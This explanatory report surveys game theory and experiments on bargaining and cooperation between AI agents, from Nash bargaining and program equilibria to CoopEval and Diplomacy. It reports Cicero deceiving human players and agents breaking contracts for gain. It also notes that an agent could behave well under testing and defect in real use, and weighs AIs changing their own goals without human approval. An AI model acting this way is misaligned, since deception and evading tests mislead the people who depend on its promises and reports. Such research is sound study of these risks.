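In a dispute over compute (computing capacity), gaining more of it also makes a side stronger. Suppose the two countries in Dai's example were AI groups, and A accepted $8.5 trillion of the $10 trillion worth of compute. If the extra compute raised A's chance of winning a war from 0.9 to 0.99, war would now be worth $8.9 trillion to A. That is more than its share under the deal, so A would have reason to reopen negotiations.

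### Choosing among the possible deals

Even if the parties keep every promise, the bargaining range contains many deals, and they disagree about which is best. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. This deal is called the Nash bargaining solution.

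Suppose two AI groups are dividing 100 units of compute, and would have 20 and 40 units if the talks failed. If the first group gets *x* units, it gains *x* − 20 and the second gains (100 − *x*) − 40, or 60 − *x*. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains, so the first group gets 40 units and the second gets 60. Each group then gains 20 units, and the product is 400. An equal split would give a product of 30 × 10 = 300.

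Unlike a merger, Nash's rule does not need a common scale for the two parties' utilities. If one party multiplies all its numbers by ten, every product is also multiplied by ten and the best split stays the same. But a party can gain by lying or making threats. If the first group falsely convinces the second that it would have 40 units without a deal, its share rises from 40 to 50. If the second group can credibly threaten to leave the first with nothing, its own share rises from 60 to 70.

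The parties may also disagree about what is fair. The second group might insist on Nash's solution because both sides gain the same amount, while the first insists on equal shares. If each instructs its negotiator to accept nothing less, they demand 50 + 60 = 110 units when only 100 are available. The talks fail, the groups end up with 20 and 40, and the other 40 units are lost. Either proposal would have left both groups better off than no deal.

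Mathematical rules can clash in the same way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative to Nash's, divides the gains in proportion to the most that each party could gain. Suppose the first group cannot use more than 50 units. Nash's rule still gives 40 and 60. The first group could now gain at most 30 units and the second at most 40, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 37 and 63. If each group commits to the rule that favours it, together they demand 103 of the 100 units available, and the talks fail.

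Disagreement about what would happen without a deal can be just as damaging. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. In one version, a player that dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. The players could toss a coin to decide who dares, which is worth 3 to each on average. But a player that thinks the other would swerve without a deal expects to get 5 by daring, so it will turn down the coin toss. If both players think this way, they cannot reach a deal, even if they could enforce one perfectly.

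### Agents that read each other's code

Software might be able to make credible promises without an enforcer. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

A program can be written to cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and to defect otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two such programs cooperate and get 2 each. A principal that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and nobody punishes a breach. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) says that Tennenholtz's version of this result reproduced an older one.

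Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both principals submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching, because the other's program will defect whatever it reads. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that the fixed-move equilibria of any game remain equilibria when programs can read each other's code.

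Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. If two companies wrote their agents separately, the programs would almost never match.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a more robust program, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The details of the other program's code no longer matter, as long as its cooperation has a short enough proof. Nobody can exploit the program, provided that its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect.

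If a program cooperates only when it can first prove that its opponent will, two copies of it will cooperate with each other, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. This is hard to guess, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, about 95 per cent predicted that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

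The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It relies on the self-referential sentence "If the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If the agents verify it, they can also verify that both will cooperate, and verifying that makes them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. This reasoning is a proof of the sentence, short enough for the agents to find, so they verify it and cooperate.

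The same logic can also prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues examine a program that seems kinder because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other. They left open what happens when the kinder program meets the stricter one, but Duclaux and colleagues have since given a computer-checked proof that the stricter program defects and the kinder one cooperates. Designing agents to be generous could therefore lead to worse results than designing them to be careful.

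Critch and colleagues suggest that human organisations could use the stricter program's reasoning. Inspectors from each organisation would examine the other's policies and staff, and establish that it cooperates whenever it knows its partner will. Both organisations would then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would give each side the knowledge its policies require before it cooperates, although it is not a contract and has no enforcement mechanism. A treaty between AI groups could work similarly if each group could inspect the other thoroughly enough.

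Searching through possible proofs can take an impractical amount of computing. Critch and colleagues mention an alternative, published by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld in 2019, in which the programs simulate each other. If each program always simulated the other, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld's program therefore has a small chance, say 10 per cent, of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. Each layer of simulation has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so the process ends, and two such programs always cooperate. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects gets 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, while one that always cooperates gets 2.

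Contracts that a third party enforces, and mediators that play on the parties' behalf, can also support cooperation without anyone reading code. But none of these devices determines which deal the parties should choose. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld note, previous work shows that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee for itself. In the compute example, if each group can guarantee itself its disagreement point, the programs could sustain a split of 21 and 79 units just as they could sustain one of 40 and 60.

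### Commitment races

The ability to commit can cause conflict. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does better to swerve, for a payoff of 1, than to crash, for a payoff of −9. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit at once, they crash. A situation in which each side rushes to commit before the other is called a commitment race.

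In a 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, Jesse Clifton brought such problems together with Fearon's. Clifton asked how advanced AI systems could make threats and promises credible, and which ways of bargaining would help them settle disputes peacefully. A later agenda from the Center gives an example of a race. Two AIs can each build a successor that will demand 60 per cent of some resource and never back down. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in demands totalling 120 per cent before either sees that the other has done the same.

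A race to commit first also discourages careful thought, because a party that waits to learn more may find that its rival has already committed. Conditional commitments solve only part of the problem. An AI could demand 60 per cent unless its rival has already committed to demanding more than 40. This avoids a clash, but it gives a rival that knows about the exception a strong reason to commit to more than 40 first. An AI that can show its code to prove it will keep its promises can also use it to prove it will carry out its threats.

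### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties that cannot agree on how to divide something may still agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study safe Pareto improvements, which are certain to leave nobody worse off even if nobody can predict how the bargaining would have gone.

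In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative who decides whether to demand the desert or give it up. Each country can also choose whether to raise an army. A country without an army would be defenseless against a country with one, so by default both representatives raise armies, and if both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

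The countries can instead give their representatives new instructions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other issues matching ones. The table shows made-up payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| Representatives' decisions | Result by default | Payoffs in the new instructions | Actual result under the new instructions |
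|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 (war) | −5, −5 | 1, 1 (a harmless quarrel) |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they have no reason to change whether they compromise or clash. But a clash no longer leads to war. The countries do not need to agree on who deserves the desert, or even on who would have got it.

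The argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. They ignore any option that is worse than another option whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Both assumptions are plausible for ideal players.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways AIs might use safe Pareto improvements. With a *surrogate goal*, an AI designs its successor to care about something harmless slightly more than about what the AI really values. An opponent making threats will then target the harmless thing, and little of real value is lost if it carries them out. With *simulated conflict*, both sides bargain as they normally would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This second approach is a form of what DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call renegotiation in *Safe Pareto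 Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their programs first work out what they would have done by default, and if the result would be wasteful, they move to an outcome that is better for both.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how far side payments can extend the method. They give one player in Chicken an extra option, to concede, which gives the other player 8 and the conceding player nothing. A rational player would never concede without a deal, but the players can use the option in one. They each write down a move, reveal their moves at the same time, and act on the result in a way they have agreed in advance. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash five times out of twelve and otherwise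 both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of the −9 from a certain crash. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same incentives as before on a smaller scale.

These deals can still fail. A party that expects a clash to do it little harm might choose a more aggressive representative, as people with good insurance may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to accept such a deal only if they believe it will not encourage the other side to demand more. The parties might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. Finally, an early AI could rule these deals out by accident. For example, if its developer strictly prohibits it from changing its goals without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available to ask. The Center regards that as a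 reason to write a narrow exception, but any exception that lets an AI change its own goals unsupervised is risky.

### What real AI systems lack

The most demanding assumption in this work is that agents can verify each other's code. Agents built on language models would have to compare the billions of learned numbers that make up each model, because the code that runs it reveals little. A match would show that two agents are copies of the same model. But copies can serve rival principals, as they did in Anthropic's marketplace, so an agent that cooperates only with its copies would need to compare instructions and context as well. It would also need some assurance that the files it inspected were the ones running.

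The proof-based approach is further out of reach, since nobody can currently prove much about what a large language model will do in an open-ended negotiation. This is a bigger obstacle than randomness, because the approach can work even when programs act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of their program that cooperates with probability 0.95 if it can prove that the other will cooperate at least that often, and two such programs both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

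Partial information about an opponent might be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received information about their opponents on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Programs that earned more became more common over time. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, and the information concerned their opponents' behaviour, every simulated population ended in mutual defection at an information level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with complete information. The exact threshold depends on the eight programs chosen, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that such toy programs differ from language models. Still, the result suggests that gradual improvements in transparency could have little effect for a long time and then a large one.

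Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each agent can change what it does without changing anything the other can observe, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on testing, because an agent that can distinguish a test from the real negotiation can behave well in the test and then break its word in the negotiation. The other side will have learned nothing useful from the test.

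Bargaining theory also assumes that the parties know their own goals and, in many models, each other's. Nash's rule requires a number for every outcome and a known disagreement point. Nobody can read a list of such numbers out of a language model, and the model often acts for a person who has told it only part of what they want. Safe Pareto improvements require less, because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would go, but the parties must still know which outcomes are better for whom. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that representatives have no interests of their own, unlike the centres that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues model.

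Commitments by today's agents also last only as long as their operators allow. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions, retrain the model or shut it down, so a rival has to trust the company as well as the agent. The assumption that representatives play equivalent games the same way may also fail, because a language model might react to the word "war" even when the payoffs are identical. Researchers can easily test this by having a model play a game many times with and without the word. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones.

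Some of the theory needs less access to an agent's inner workings. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that the other party can tell are broken by watching the game, such as a promise not to use a particular weapon. Such promises would let AI groups make some agreements without being able to read each other's code or goals. The groups would still need a reason to keep their word when a breach would come too late for the other side to respond.

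## Experiments with enforced agreements

Nobody can yet prove what a language model will do, so an AI agent has little reason to trust another to keep a deal. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by having the program that runs the game enforce every deal. They can then test whether agents recognise a good agreement, write one and accept it.

This approach is older than today's agents. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested it with agents that learned to play games by trial and error. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to the others, and the apples stop growing. One agent could propose a contract, such as a payment for each piece of waste that another agent removes. If all the others accepted, the program made the payments automatically.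 The agents could still act as they liked, but they could not break the contract, because the program changed their rewards directly.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that such contracts can always produce the highest possible total reward in equilibrium. The proof assumes that one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that everyone sees the full state of the game, and that contracts can be detailed enough. The proposer keeps the whole improvement, because it needs to offer the others only what they would get without a contract. Letting several agents propose removes the guarantee, because an agent can then use its own proposal to improve its bargaining position when it refuses someone else's.

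Groups of two, four and eight agents played five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation in groups of every size. Standard training worked less well in the apple game with four or eight agents, perhaps because the agents had to judge contracts before learning how to behave under them. The researchers therefore had agents practise under random contracts first, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, agents trained this way almost always did at least as well as a single controller in charge of all of them.

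The agents chose only one number, such as the price per piece of waste, and the researchers designed the rest of the contract. The agents also had to learn each game from scratch. A language model can read the rules of any game, so researchers can keep the same players and change only the rules.

### Four games and four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested enforced agreements in CoopEval. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before answering. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own points. They left out the games' names and gave the moves neutral labels, although one Gemini response still identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

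The agents also played three other social dilemmas:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price, and the other earns $2 less than it. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so both end up at $2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a business that quadruples the money, while the owner decides whether to share the returns. The owner always earns more by keeping everything, so the investor does better to hold back.
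- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 1.5 points. But a player gets back only half of each point it contributes, so it does better to keep the point.

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms, meaning changes to the rules that leave the original moves available and create no extra points.

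Under **repetition**, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and each agent sees the last three rounds. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until its partner defects, and defects from then on. The game lasts five rounds on average, so the partner can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points by always cooperating and 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 by defecting from the start.

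Under **reputation**, agents get a new partner each round and see records of past play. The simple version covers the partner's own recent rounds. The fuller version adds the histories of the partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners.

Under **mediation**, an agent can make its own move or delegate it to a mediator, a simple program that counts the players who have delegated and makes the same move for all of them. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If A delegates, B gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If A plays for itself, B earns the same by delegating as by defecting. B therefore never does better by defecting than by delegating.

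Under **contracting**, the agents agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose a player that defects must pay the other 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. Like the fine in the first section, this rule makes cooperating the better move whatever the other player does, but it also compensates a cooperator whose partner defects.

The agents write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent designs one, looks at all the proposals and votes for any it approves of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the program breaks ties at random. Agents then decide whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them do. A mediator needs no signatures, since each agent decides whether to delegate to it.

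### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For example, if mutual defection is an equilibrium and every player prefers mutual cooperation, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives them the payoffs of cooperating. For repetition and reputation, the chance of further rounds must also be high enough, and reputation must show the deeper histories.

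Each time, the proof has players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all fall back on the original equilibrium. The threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium.

Reputation needs deeper histories because punishing a defector also means defecting. If B defects against C because C has cheated others, an agent that sees only B's record cannot tell whether B was cheating or punishing a cheat. B may then choose not to punish C in order to protect its own reputation, so the threat of punishment is no longer credible. With the simple version of reputation, where agents see only a partner's own record, cooperation is an equilibrium only in a weaker sense that allows threats nobody would want to carry out. The experiments had only this weaker guarantee for repetition and both kinds of reputation, because agents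 saw just three rounds of history.

The theorem does not guarantee that agents will reach the better outcome. If everyone rejects every contract and defects, no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, because one signature cannot bring a contract into force. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium under every mechanism, and researchers need experiments to find out which equilibrium language models reach.

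### What the models did

In the table, 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 the score if everyone cooperates. The first column of numbers is the average score of all six players over the four games. The second is the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models spread through the population.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
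| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six players defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where eight more recent models defected essentially every time but GPT-4o did not.

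The second column shows a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out because the others exploit it. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the models that cooperate reliably earn the most, so cooperation spreads. But the models do not learn in this simulation. It predicts which of six existing models users would choose, and the result might not hold for models that companies train to win such games.

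Repetition achieved about 77 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, but only about 33 per cent in the three-player public goods game. Contracting achieved 84 per cent in the first game and 88 per cent in the second. The games differ in more than the number of players, but the result suggests that several AI groups might need a formal agreement where two could cooperate because they expected to meet again.

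The ranking also depends on why agents fail to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fifth game, the stag hunt, in which each player gets 5 points if both hunt a stag, but a player that hunts the stag alone gets less than it would by hunting a hare. Cooperation is already an equilibrium in this game, so each player needs only some assurance that the other will cooperate. Of the mechanisms, simple reputation did best, averaging 4.96 points, and contracting did worst, averaging 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B struggled with the contracts, which added unnecessary complexity to the game.

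### Why reputation did worst

Reputation often failed in the first round, before any agent had a history. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except Gemini defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time in that round. Agents then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so early defections led to more. Agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

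Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 per cent of their reasoning, far more than under any other mechanism. Agents seemed to do worse with more information. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the history from three rounds to two raised the average score in the fuller version from 1.36 points to 1.54. Agents also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a good reputation is worth less then.

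In a later post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggested that mechanisms work better when agents can easily see how they should respond. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas agents have to work out what a history means. The agents also had no way to agree on norms for judging one another, such as whether it is acceptable to defect against a cheat. Tewolde warned that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that other versions could change the ranking.

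Agents that know they tend to make the same choices may be able to cooperate without histories or contracts. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of nine models defected at 0 and cooperated fully at 100, switching between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 and not at all at 100. This method was among the three best mechanisms they compared. But Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, so anyone who could fake the score could exploit them.

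### Agreements the agents wrote

One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents could vote for it. In most of the games, 70 to 90 per cent of votes produced at least one proposal that every player approved, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the agents' contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, Claude's contracts succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 to 67 per cent for the other models' contracts.

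The models had more trouble with mediators than with contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators were good enough that if all the players delegated, none would gain by backing out. The rates were lower in the other two games, partly because GPT-4o wrote poor mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to good mediators. This explains why contracting did better than mediation at first, but no better after these weaker models became rare.

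A contract that everyone signs can still benefit some players more than others. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation without side payments. Claude averaged 0.85, less than its 1.04 without a contract. These averages are very uncertain, especially Claude's. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though this problem mostly went away as models that occasionally defected became rarer.

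CoopEval's contracts contain only a number for each move. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets agents bargain in words. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One starts with red chips, the other with blue, and each also has two green chips, so they may need each other's help. Before moving, they can agree which squares each will supply the chips for.

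In one version, a separate language model turns the deal into code that transfers the chips automatically. In another, this judge model keeps a record of the conversation and decides at each step whether the deal covers that step. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does. The second version is closer to a treaty in plain language, whose effect depends on who interprets it.

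### The rules for reaching a deal

How agents reach a deal also matters, even if the program carries out every deal. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four AI buyers and four AI sellers trade under five sets of rules. The experiment used four models and changed only the rules of exchange. Each agent could trade one item per period. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from three trades.

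| Rules | How a trade happens | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices, and buyers choose one or pass | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices, and sellers choose one or pass | 66.2% |
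| Bilateral bargaining | The program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side makes one proposal | 56.4% |

Bilateral bargaining is the closest of these to a meeting between two groups' ambassadors. Some of its poor result comes from random pairing, which often misses the best matches. But if every pair that could gain had traded, the average would still have been about 84 per cent. It fell 28 points short of that because the buyer bid too little or the seller asked too much. Ambassadors who could make more than one proposal might do better.

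The side that named the prices got the smaller share. Buyers got 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers posted offers, but 14.3 per cent when buyers posted bids. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer takes everything. The results may differ because Chupilkin's sellers competed for the same buyers, while the theorem has only one proposer.

A model that does well under one set of rules may do badly under another. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all of the possible gain in the call market but only 35 per cent in the continuous double auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81 per cent. In bilateral bargaining, Gemini achieved 81 per cent and Claude 33 per cent. Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs over five periods, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The results are still a good reason to test an AI ambassador under the rules it will face.

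### What the program does for the players

The program that runs these games tracks every move, detects at once when a player owes a payment, and collects it. Nobody does this for AI groups in an open environment. Mediation and contracting, the two most successful mechanisms in CoopEval, depend on the program most, while repetition and reputation need only an accurate record of past moves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), agents that were free to break their contracts did so against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes.

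The agents in these games also have only points at stake. An agent that loses points does not lose its computing power or let down a real principal, and it knows exactly what every outcome is worth. The contracts assume that a point is worth the same to every agent, but an AI group might refuse any compensation for giving up something it cannot replace.

Each player in these experiments is a single agent, so nobody has to decide who may sign for a group or what happens if its members disagree. If a group of a thousand agents made a treaty and three of them broke it, the other side would have to decide whether to punish the three or the whole group.

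The games also include no outsiders whom an agreement could harm. Full cooperation in the traveller's dilemma means that both sellers charge $5 instead of $2. After the better-scoring models spread, sellers reached that price under repetition, mediation and contracting. CoopEval counts this as a perfect score, but the higher price would harm the sellers' customers, as a cartel does.

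## Experiments with agreements that can be broken

Treaties between AI groups would usually have no program to collect fines or block forbidden moves. Researchers have therefore also studied games in which players can break their promises. The best-known is Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each command a country's armies and fleets and try to capture a majority of the provinces called supply centres. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so allies advance faster than players who fight alone. The players negotiate before each turn and then submit their moves at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

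### Contracts between Diplomacy players

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, ran the founding experiment in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). They began with agents that already played Diplomacy well without communicating. Each agent had one neural network that suggested likely moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning. The researchers left these networks unchanged and gave the agents a way to make deals about the coming turn. At first, the agents could not break these deals.

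The researchers tested two negotiation protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal** allows only one deal, a peace contract. Neither party may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help another unit to do so. The contract takes effect if both parties propose it, and an agent can be at peace with several others at once.
- **Propose-Choose** allows each agent to offer every other agent a joint plan that fixes all the moves of both sides. Each agent then chooses one plan from those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same plan. An agent that asks for too much will probably lose its partner to someone with a better offer.

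An agent evaluates a deal by simulating the next turn. For a peace contract, it samples moves that all seven players might make without the contract and calculates its average chance of winning. It then replaces any of the two parties' moves that would break the peace and recalculates. If peace improves its chances, it proposes the contract.

Joint plans are harder to evaluate because players have at least 10²¹ legal combinations of moves each turn. The agent samples promising moves for both sides, combines them into plans and scores each plan with the Nash bargaining solution. It sets each side's disagreement point at what that side could get without the deal, including by making a deal with someone else.

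Kramár and colleagues put agents that could negotiate into games with agents that could not, and played 10,000 games with each mixture. When the negotiators could agree on joint plans, they won up to 2.49 times as often as the other agents. When they could agree on peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

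### Breaking contracts and punishing breaches

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. One type signed contracts, then chose its moves as if it had not. Another assumed that its partner would keep the contract, simulated the results of many moves and picked the best one, whether or not the contract allowed it. Even with these simple methods, contract-breakers won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

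One defence was to refuse all further deals with an agent that had broken one. This greatly reduced the breakers' advantage and sometimes reversed it. A stronger defence was to punish the breaker. After a breach, a sanctioning agent chose the moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the breaker's. Suppose one move would give the victim a 20 per cent chance and the breaker 30 per cent, while another would give them 18 and 10 per cent. An ordinary agent would choose the first move, but a sanctioning agent would choose the second, giving up 2 percentage points of its own chance to lower the breaker's by 20. When sanctioning agents outnumbered breakers, the breakers won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

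These agents broke contracts for even a slight gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore built one that kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Human players sometimes use the same strategy. The researchers tuned both thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept at least 99.7 per cent of its contracts. With peace contracts, its breaches came on average on turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns on average, and it won 53 per cent of the games in which it broke a contract. Over all games, it won only 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents with peace contracts and 1.0 per cent more often with joint plans.

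Sanctions therefore made nearly all promises reliable, but agents still had a reason to break one at the right moment. Punishing also sets back the agent that does it, especially when many agents break their contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, they might gradually stop punishing breaches or start breaking contracts themselves. The researchers suggested that playing many games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Repeated play did help language models cooperate in CoopEval, although less than enforced contracts did.

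### Cicero's promises

The DeepMind agents exchanged only formal contracts, but in the same year Meta presented Cicero, an agent that negotiated in English. A planning system chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Meta had trained Cicero on a "truthful" selection of human messages and called it "largely honest and helpful".

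Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed that description after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that a later change of plan cannot explain the false promise, since Cicero agreed on the attack before it reassured England. In another game, after a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

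*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often Cicero broke its word in 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Software extracted the moves that players promised in messages and compared them with the moves they made. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of those to one another. These figures are low partly because they count every message, including those that promised nothing. Only about half the breaches that the software flagged were real, so the gap between Cicero and people is uncertain. People nevertheless suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of one another's.

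Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, apparently by choosing better moves rather than by cooperating. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent for suggestions from other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres. The DeepMind negotiators gained much more from talking, probably because their contracts specified both sides' moves and were binding.

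Players can also show commitment through their moves. Meta's Diplodocus, an agent for a version of Diplomacy without messages, often played Germany as a naval power, although Germany traditionally depends on its armies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra still avoids the full opening because it relies entirely on one alliance, which feels "uncomfortably committal". Such a move can be more convincing than a message because the player has something to lose if the alliance fails.

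### Language models in Diplomacy

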